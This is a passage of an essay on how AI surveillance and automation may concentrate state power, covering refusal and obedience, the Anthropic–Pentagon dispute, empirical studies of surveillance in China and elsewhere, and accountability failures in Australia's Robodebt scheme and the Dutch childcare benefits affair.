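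Real people don't decide independently whether to obey. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what looked like increasingly severe electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused first, only 4 of 40 continued to the maximum. Researchers still argue about how many volunteers believed the shocks were real, but the difference suggests that people find it much easier to refuse after seeing others refuse.

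Another of Milgram's variations suggests that the same refusal rate may not apply to large and small groups. When an actor gave the shocks and the volunteer had only a minor supporting task, 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. Dividing a job among many people can make each of them feel less responsible, so people in a huge bureaucracy may be less likely to refuse than those in a small team. But a ruler who needs only 50 people can choose them for their loyalty and pay them very well.

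Using machines makes it even less realistic to assume that each decision is independent. If a ruler replaces 950 officials with 950 copies of one AI model, the copies will tend to respond to the same order in the same way. If the developer has successfully trained the model to refuse illegal orders, the whole system could stop at once, a stronger check than scattered human refusals. But a ruler who can have the model retrained can remove that check from every copy at once.

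### A kind operator

A kind and careful mayor might control a system that can suspend any resident's driving licence or bus pass in seconds, with no appeal, and never use it unfairly. If freedom just means that nobody interferes with you, her residents have lost none of it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit disagrees. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person *dominates* another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not they do. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person doing it to respect the interests and opinions of those affected. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. The mayor's residents are in a similar but milder position. They have reason to flatter her, to be careful about what they say at council meetings and to hope that the next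 mayor is as nice.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that Pettit's standard makes freedom impossible, because a large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on someone, so everyone is dominated all the time. But the neighbours would first have to form a group, and any of them could refuse to join or could warn the victim, while the mayor only has to type a name. If domination comes in degrees, it increases as the number of people who have to cooperate falls, so a system like hers would harm residents even under a good mayor. A quick appeal to a court she doesn't control would remove much of the problem, because she would have to justify what she did.

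### Engineers, suppliers and the people who enter the data

Automation also makes a ruler depend on the people who build the models, repair the servers and enter the data, and they may be harder to replace than police officers.

In RAND's work on China, Rinaldi and Mei conclude that AI moves the weaknesses of internal security to new places without removing them. A central platform is a single point of failure, so one fault, or presumably one hostile engineer, could disrupt work once spread across hundreds of offices. Trying to catch trouble early produces more false positives. Local officials also have strong incentives to manipulate data. An official whose promotion depends on a quiet county has a reason to leave a protest out of the system, and the leadership in Beijing may then know less than it thinks. Local officials find it harder to falsify camera footage and phone records that go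 directly to the platform, which is one reason for a central government to want them.

Engineers have sometimes refused to work on AI for the state. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work. Employers can also tell staff that they have no say in how their work is used. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, mentioned American military action in Iran and Venezuela at a staff meeting and told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt quotes the remark from a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed.

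Nobody can rule entirely alone with today's technology, as the objection says, but that doesn't show that engineers would restrain a ruler as well as constables did. A thousand constables live among the people they police, and some will have a brother or a neighbour in the crowd. Fifty engineers could each do the ruler much more damage than a constable could, but they may have less reason to, because they may work in another city, see only rows of data and never learn what happened to anyone.

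### When a supplier says no

A dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department has tested how much a supplier can limit a government's use of its AI. By early 2026 the military and the intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other work. The department then demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the restrictions on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

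In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said he supported lawful foreign intelligence work and that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He worried that the law on domestic surveillance had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can automatically assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

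Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the military had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But he said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO says it 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth likewise insisted on unrestricted access "for every LAWFUL purpose", Common Dreams reports.

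Both sides said they opposed illegal mass surveillance, but they disagreed about who should decide on lawful mass surveillance. If buying location data is legal, analysing it with AI may be legal too, and a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. These statements do not show that the department planned to do this.

The Pentagon's position has a serious democratic argument behind it. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company, and a company that can veto military decisions has a lot of power. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. But a supplier's veto still makes power less concentrated in the sense used here, because the government then needs the consent of an independent body. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called on Congress to set binding rules, which would take the decision away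 from both the Pentagon and companies.

#### The designation and the courts

The government's response went beyond ending a contract. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the administrative record behind these actions "slim". She ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly.

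On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's second designation, which it had made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block work the department considered necessary and authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in work for the department but doesn't ban Anthropic's products across the federal government.

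Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was deployed. The court still found it enough for the designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its own models, so the role that lets a supplier act as a check by refusing the government can also help the government to call that supplier a risk.

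Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in late November 2026.

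#### How much the refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). But by September, 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, a figure Michael confirmed, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). On 20 November he said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement.

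The Pentagon could move the work because it already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government that needs only one of four interchangeable suppliers is blocked only if all four refuse, whereas a single refusal can stop an order that needs every one of a thousand officials to comply. If each supplier independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the government would still find a willing one about 94 per cent of the time.

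Suppliers don't decide independently either, because each can see what happened to Anthropic. Lin found that the government had acted "based on a desire to make a public example" of the company. Anthropic told investors that keeping its limits had cost it revenue, though it still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company might not survive the same treatment, and its directors would know that when deciding whether to refuse.

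## Does it weaken opposition? The evidence

Police forces tend to buy surveillance equipment where they already face trouble, so a simple comparison of cities would probably show more unrest where there is more surveillance, even if the equipment worked well. To test the argument's fifth premise, that surveillance weakens opposition, researchers have to separate the effect of the equipment from the reasons for buying it.

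### Face recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to test whether AI surveillance weakens opposition. The four economists counted 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a project whose software extracts events from news reports around the world. They then searched nearly three million government contracts for deals between the police and companies that make face-recognition software. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

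The economists first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. Their unit was the standard deviation, a common measure of how widely figures vary. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

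Something else, such as a local economic slump, could still have affected both unrest and police purchases of software. To address this, the economists used the weather, which can influence whether people gather on a given day but gives the police no obvious reason to order software. They used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather measurements best predicted unrest. One of the most useful was thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China. When the economists used only the unrest that these combinations predicted, its estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. That may be too high, because the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate was 0.24 when the economists tried 100 different splits.

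They then tested whether the purchases worked. Weather that favoured unrest led to fewer additional incidents in prefectures where the police had already built up more AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, so weather that would normally bring four additional incidents to a prefecture would bring only three. When police had bought AI and high-resolution cameras together, the same increase cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone made no difference. The amount of AI made little difference in weather that discouraged unrest, so these results do not mean that AI reduced overall unrest by a quarter.

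Unlike the weather, AI purchases are under the police's control, and a city that buys a lot of AI may also be better run. To check this, the economists ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis with AI that should have no effect on unrest because other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had bought it. This AI did not significantly reduce unrest. Differences in earlier unrest or police recruitment did not explain the result either, so good government in general is an unlikely explanation. But a police force that buys AI might also do other things to prevent protests, such as recruiting informers, that these data would miss.

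A year after buying AI, police forces also hired significantly fewer officers, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The figures cover only new recruits, so they do not show that the forces shrank.

The suppliers also benefited. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more pieces of software, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of this software was for ordinary businesses, and the companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues see a cycle in which repression funds innovation, which then makes repression more effective. However, the number of products is a poor measure of their quality, and the economists found only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies.

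They claim only that AI contributes to the Chinese state's power to coerce people, not that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

#### What the contracts and news reports miss

A contract shows that the police bought something, but not that they used it. Given the ageing hardware and fragmented software in China's camera network, some equipment may never have worked properly. The list of suppliers also includes large companies such as Hikvision and Baidu, so some contracts may have been for ordinary equipment. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, so they cast more doubt on its size than on its existence.

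Protests missing from the GDELT data are a more serious problem. Han Zhang and Jennifer Pan used AI to search Chinese social media posts and identified more than 100,000 protests and similar events between 2010 and 2017. That is more than ten times the number of episodes in the GDELT data, which cover a period only a year shorter. On average, only about a quarter of the GDELT episodes were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for policy changes, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

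Part of the apparent fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting, if cities with more police AI also keep more unrest out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently from one another. This is somewhat reassuring, but officials who discourage reporting on one kind of unrest may discourage it on all three.

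### Arrests in place of benefits

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, predicts that a dictatorship with better surveillance will make more targeted arrests and spend less on services that benefit everyone. Suppose a county has 100 people who would organise a protest and 10,000 who might join one. Officials don't know who the 100 are, because people hide their opinions from a government that might punish them. So the officials pay for services such as clinics to keep the 10,000 content. This won't win over the organisers, but they can't do much without followers. If surveillance reveals who the 100 are, jailing them becomes cheaper than pleasing everyone else.

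He tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that reached different parts of China at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. For example, if a blacklisted petitioner booked a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. The second phase put street cameras into about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

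Xu compared changes over time in counties with and without each system, a method called *difference-in-differences*. The method removes the effect of any fixed difference between counties, but it assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the system.

| Outcome | Surveillance system | Estimated difference from other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | Databases and identity checks | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
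| Welfare spending | Databases and identity checks | About 31 million yuan lower per county |
| Agricultural spending | Databases and identity checks | About 10 million yuan lower per county |
| Education spending | Databases and identity checks | No clear difference |
| Political detentions | Street cameras | About 0.1 more per county each year |
| Hospital beds | Street cameras | 2.4% fewer |
| Grain production | Street cameras | 4.7% lower |

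The increase in detentions is large compared with the average of 0.13 per county each year, but it is about one more detention per county every ten years. Xu took the cases from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, which draws on lists from human rights groups and misses people those groups never hear about.

By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more detentions than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance. The other counties may also have installed their own cameras by then.

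The lower figures for welfare and farming mean that spending grew more slowly in counties with surveillance than in the rest, not that officials cut these budgets. The farming results are the least convincing, because street cameras in towns have no obvious connection with grain. Xu uses farm production as a sign of how much officials spent on agriculture, but production would also fall if the pilot counties were losing farmland to growing towns. He adjusts for land area, population and industry, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

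If Xu is right, surveillance harms people who would never protest, because the government has less reason to buy their support. But he measures what officials did, and more arrests do not necessarily mean weaker opposition. The first phase of the project also used little or no AI, so his results are mainly about the value of knowing whom to arrest.

### Comparing countries

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) looks beyond China, covering dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. It combines experts' ratings of six practices, including monitoring social media, censoring it and shutting down the internet, into an index of digital repression. When a country's score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of having at least one anti-government protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58 per cent.

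Increases in digital repression also came with more torture and political killing, according to other expert ratings. Frantz and colleagues think this is because a government with better information knows whom to attack. That counts against Tokson's suggestion that better surveillance may make a dictatorship less violent. Frantz and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether digital repression helps dictatorships survive.

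Only one of the six ratings measures monitoring, which makes the study a weak test of surveillance. Shutting down the internet, for example, makes it harder to organise a protest even without monitoring. Experts may also rate a country as more repressive because they see few protests there, although the researchers reduced this risk by comparing each year's protests with the previous year's ratings.

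Cambodia, which the researchers use as an example, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of surveillance from other causes of a fall in protests. Its government set up a "Cyber War Team" in 2014 to monitor the internet, and protests fell from 36 that year to one in 2017. But the government had also used violence against protesters, and in 2017 Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party.

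*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) examines whether Chinese technology makes the governments that receive it more repressive. It covers 153 projects by the telecommunications company Huawei, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a large enough project, the researchers used data from countries without one to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

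In autocracies, Huawei's projects increased internet filtering, internet shutdowns and the monitoring of social media by 20 to 25 per cent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 per cent of that gap. Democracies showed no clear change. The researchers found no similar effect from the general spread of the internet or from other kinds of Chinese aid, which suggests that Huawei's equipment or support mattered.

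The way Uganda and Costa Rica used the technology may help explain the difference. Huawei engineers reportedly helped Ugandan police intercept the messages of Bobi Wine, a musician who became the country's leading opposition politician. Huawei has denied this. In Costa Rica, one of the largest recipients of Huawei projects, prosecutors raided the president's offices in 2020 over a unit that had compiled confidential personal data, and the unit was shut down.

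In democracies with weak courts, press and civil society, Huawei projects were associated with more internet shutdowns and social media monitoring, though the average for democracies does not show this. The study relies on expert ratings and incomplete records of secret contracts, and some of the projects were ordinary training programmes. It also does not establish whether the added repression reduces protest. In Uganda's 2021 presidential election, Wine still won about 35 per cent of the official vote.

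### What people stop reading and writing

Surveillance could also weaken opposition without any arrests, through chilling effects. These are hard to measure, because researchers have to work out what people would have done without surveillance. Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 gave them an unusual opportunity to do this, because many people suddenly learned how much internet data American intelligence agencies were collecting.

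In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared page views for 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after the Snowden leaks of June 2013. His data ran from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the leaks, then fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation, and kept declining afterwards. Penney's comparison groups of articles did not show the same drop.

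Page views don't show why people stopped reading. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had drawn attention to terrorism, so interest might have fallen by the summer anyway. But a separate study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people also searched Google less often for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

Surveys are more direct evidence but less reliable, because people may misjudge or misreport their own behaviour. PEN America, an association of writers, surveyed more than 500 American writers a few months after the leaks. About one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. In a later PEN survey of 772 writers in 50 countries, about a third of those in free countries and about 60 per cent of those in unfree ones said they had avoided a topic or seriously considered doing so. Writers who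 worry about surveillance may have been more likely to answer.

Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier expect AI to make chilling effects much stronger. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), they argue that people censor themselves more when surveillance is personal, when its consequences are uncertain and when it comes from someone with authority. AI could combine all three. For example, a person who drops litter might immediately get a message with their name and a fine.

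Penney and Schneier also share Marlinspike's concern that people must be able to break a law before a society can decide that the law is wrong. They conclude that social progress becomes impossible to the extent that AI surveillance removes that ability.

Their article is an opinion piece and contains no measurements. The evidence from 2013 supports the more modest claim that some people read and write less about sensitive subjects when they think a government is watching. Someone who avoids an article about car bombs may still go to a protest. But Americans had little reason to expect punishment for reading Wikipedia, and people in a dictatorship have much more to fear.

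### The lasting effects of Stasi informers

The Stasi had more informers per person in some parts of East Germany than in others, partly because of differences between its district offices. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, uses this variation to study the effects of surveillance long after it ended. It compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders, where living conditions were otherwise similar.

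After German reunification, people in East German counties that had had more Stasi informers trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and more unemployment, and were less likely to be self-employed. The comparison shows the Stasi's effect only if the counties would have been alike without it, which is more plausible for neighbouring counties than for distant ones.

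Low trust probably makes it harder to organise an opposition, since people who suspect their neighbours are less likely to plan a protest with them. Yet East Germans did organise in 1989, when the Stasi's network was still in place.

AI surveillance might damage trust less than human informants do. Some of the later distrust in East Germany may have come from betrayal by friends and colleagues, whereas a camera doesn't give anyone a reason to suspect a friend. Xu argues that digital surveillance gives dictators an advantage because they can watch people with less harm to social trust and economic growth. But if software mainly reads private messages, people may become wary of writing to one another, even if they still trust their friends.

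### Public support, and what changes it

Many people in China approve of the systems that monitor them. In 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 people online about social credit. About 80 per cent approved of it, 1 per cent disapproved and the rest were neutral. In a later survey, she and her colleagues found that people in China accepted face recognition more readily than people in Germany, Britain or the United States.

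Some respondents may have been afraid to criticise the government. Others may have approved because they knew only part of what these systems do. Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao tested the second explanation in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), a field experiment with 750 university students in three regions. Support fell significantly among students who read that the government could use social credit for repression. Reading that social credit helped keep social order did not increase support, perhaps because students had already heard this from the government. Students are not typical of the population, so the size of the effect may be different for other people.

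Guo and Kostka (2025), in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, ran a larger experiment with 4,507 people in China and interviewed 50 people in ten places. They gave the experiment's participants information about eight ways the state uses digital surveillance and censorship. The information significantly reduced support for these practices. It made people only slightly more angry or afraid but greatly reduced positive feelings.

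Surveillance generally caused a stronger reaction than censorship, and people reacted most when they thought it was aimed at them personally. People between their late twenties and mid-thirties changed most, as did those who were better educated, often followed foreign news or had spent time abroad.

Participants' attitudes worsened much more when the researchers asked about hypothetical situations than when they asked about real ones. Guo and Kostka suggest that people may have hidden their opinions about real policies, or may have persuaded themselves that policies they have to live with are acceptable. If people hid their opinions, surveys overstate support for surveillance. Either way, someone who approves of a policy less in a survey may never do anything to oppose it.

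These experiments suggest that a government will struggle to make surveillance both popular and frightening. Fear works only if people know that someone may be watching them, but learning about repression makes them like the system less. Xu suggests that a government can publicise a few arrests as a warning while hiding how it found the people it arrested. That may work while few people know anyone who has been arrested, but less well as arrests increase.

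### The protests of November 2022

In November 2022, people across China protested despite one of the most extensive surveillance systems in the world. On 24 November, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese people believed that Covid restrictions had stopped residents from escaping, which officials denied. Over the next few days, crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities. Many held up blank sheets of paper to protest against censorship, and some in Shanghai called on Xi Jinping to resign.

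By then China had hundreds of millions of cameras, and health apps had helped officials track people's movements for more than two years. None of this prevented the protests. Based on Xu's theory, the reason may be that targeted arrests work by removing organisers, while these protests had few leaders and spread among people who shared a grievance. The lockdowns had affected almost everyone, so the police could not have stopped the anger by jailing a few known dissidents.

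Surveillance was more useful to the police after the protests. The New York Times reported that a man in Beijing wore a balaclava and goggles to a protest, then changed his jacket to lose the officers he thought were following him. The police rang him the next day and said they had detected his phone near the protest. Twenty minutes later, officers were at his door, although he had not told them where he lived. Elsewhere, police stopped people in the street and searched their phones for foreign apps.

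The protests died down within days, as police filled the streets and questioned people who had taken part. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. Its policy was already failing to contain the virus and was damaging the economy, so it is unclear how much the protests influenced the decision. The change also removed the protesters' main grievance, which makes it hard to say how much surveillance helped end the movement.

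The police did all this without today's language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a few days after the largest protests, and the main statistical studies use older data. Beraja and colleagues' data on contracts end in 2019, and the data on Huawei projects and Xu's data on detentions end in 2017. Newer software could read far more messages and might detect growing anger before street protests began, so the older studies may understate what surveillance can now do. It is less clear that this would have helped the police in November 2022, when a list of people angry about lockdowns might have included millions in Shanghai alone.

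## Accountability gaps: when no one answers for a decision

The claim about accountability is separate from the argument's premises about what a controller can do to people. It concerns what those people can do afterwards. An *accountability gap* exists when a decision harms someone who cannot make anyone explain it, correct it or answer for it. Such gaps can open in democracies with working courts, as they did in Australia and the Netherlands.

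### What it takes to hold someone to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or agency, and a *forum*, such as a court, parliament or auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't punish anyone, but they can report an agency to a parliament, which can put pressure on the minister responsible.

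Suppose a council stops a disabled man's benefit. If nobody at the council can tell him why, he has nothing to dispute. If the council gives a reason but no outside body will hear his case, he can only complain to the people who made the decision. If a tribunal rules for him but the council can ignore the ruling, he is no better off. Any one of these failures leaves an accountability gap. Bovens points out that publishing information doesn't close the gap, because it doesn't oblige any particular forum to examine what the agency did.

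In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience create a related problem, a *responsibility gap*. Their makers and operators can't fully predict or control what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for it. A responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame, but an accountability gap can exist even when someone clearly deserves it, if no one has the power to question them. A government can also close an accountability gap without settling who deserves blame, for example by making an agency pay for any harm its software does.

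Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci split the philosophical problem into four gaps in 2021:

- *Culpability*: it may be unfair to blame anyone for the harm.
- *Moral accountability*: people who rely on a system they don't understand may be unable to explain their own actions.
- *Public accountability*: citizens may be unable to get an explanation from public bodies.
- *Active responsibility*: the people who design and use a system may not see preventing harm as their job.

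The accountability gap described here is closest to their public accountability gap, but it also covers cases where an agency explains its decision and nothing happens as a result.

### Many hands and the nearest operator

Large organisations were hard to hold to account long before they had computers. Scholars call this the *problem of many hands*, because so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders can't tell who did what. Bovens calls the result a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", as committees amend policies, the people who wrote them change jobs, and their successors follow practices they never chose.

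He describes four ways a forum can respond. It can hold the organisation liable as a whole, blame the person at the top, hold any member responsible for everything, or work out what each person did. He considers the last the fairest, but it takes the most work. Automation adds more people to investigate, including the supplier's engineers and whoever entered the data.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that people often blame the human operator nearest to an accident, even if that operator had little control over the machine. She calls such an operator a *moral crumple zone*, because the operator shields the technology and the company behind it from blame as a car's crumple zone shields its passengers from a crash.

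In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's weak safety culture. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Similarly, a police officer who arrests the wrong person after a false alert could be held responsible for the arrest, while the people who chose the software and its settings might never have to answer for it.

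### Robodebt

In the scheme popularly known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a faulty calculation to claim that welfare recipients owed it money. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which describes how the scheme worked.

By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with figures employers had given the tax office. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then treated the average as the person's actual income.

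Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The system could spread her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$500 in each. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she would seem to owe A$200 for each fortnight out of work, or A$2,600 in total, when she actually owed nothing. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty.

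Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, and asked employers for details if they couldn't explain a discrepancy. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and left people to prove their innocence. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep these for only six months. To push people online, staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

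Many people had a chance to stop the scheme.

| Who | What they did | Why the scheme continued |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, late 2014 | Warned that averaging might not comply with the law | The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging |
| Scott Morrison, social services minister, February 2015 | Agreed that officials should work on the necessary legal changes | Officials went ahead without them |
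| Cabinet's spending committee, March 2015 | Approved the proposal | The proposal wrongly said that no new law was necessary |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017 | Reported that the system's rules reflected the law | Senior officials gave a false account of the 2014 legal advice |
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal, several rulings | Cancelled debts because averaging alone couldn't prove them | The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging on everyone else |
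| Clayton Utz, a law firm, August 2018 | Advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the draft finalised or acted on it |

The tribunal did not publish its rulings at this level, which made them easier to ignore. But the public knew something was wrong by the start of 2017, because newspapers had reported demonstrably false debts, calls from debt collectors and a young man's suicide. Ministers attacked the critics, and later cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was legal. In 2018 the Ombudsman again raised the question of whether the scheme was legal, but the department persuaded him to leave it out of his next report.

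Two people finally stopped the scheme by taking the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. But her case had led officials to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and the court declared the second applicant's debt invalid.

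The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that officials had acted dishonestly and colluded to hide that it had no legal basis.

Holding individuals to account was much harder. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided not to investigate. After complaints, the inspector who oversees that body found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent former judge reopened the matter. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's resulting report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), came out 11 years after Cabinet approved the scheme.

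The investigators found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison, who later became prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services. They referred no one for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions witnesses had made during the investigation.

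### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so even honest parents may have to return some money.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a *risk classification model*, software that scored applications for the risk that they were inaccurate and adjusted itself using new cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model used Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, giving higher scores to people who weren't Dutch. The authorities suspended payments to parents the model selected, then had a civil servant investigate, who couldn't see why the model had given a high score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

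The recovery rules made small mistakes ruinous. Suppose a family received €10,800 towards childcare costs of €12,000 but paid only €1,000 of the remaining €1,200. The authorities could demand the whole €10,800 back because of the missing €200. If someone they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, they also automatically accused that person of intent or gross negligence. Parents accused in this way could not repay in instalments. The authorities had an incentive to be harsh because they had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection.

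Families lost their homes, and some parents became ill or divorced. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each. More than 60,000 parents eventually applied for compensation, although the authorities did not accept all of them as victims.

As in Australia, there were plenty of warnings. In 2016 and 2017 four advisory bodies said that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits office, advised in 2017 that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her managers did not act. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families that August. Parents could go to court, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019 because it thought the law required this. Many politicians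 had also demanded a tough line on fraud, which made it harder for officials to argue for leniency.

The affair became a public scandal in 2018, thanks to persistent work by the parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, journalists and a few members of parliament. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The whole cabinet resigned the next month. But the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and led the next government too.

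The Dutch tax authority could not be prosecuted because the state is immune, and prosecutors decided not to investigate individual officials. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, but the fine only moved money from one part of the state to another.

It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the model. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the affair. Parents could still have been ruined over a missing signature even if the model had been unbiased. With gentler recovery rules, the biased model would have led to unfair investigations but probably far fewer evictions.

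### What AI adds

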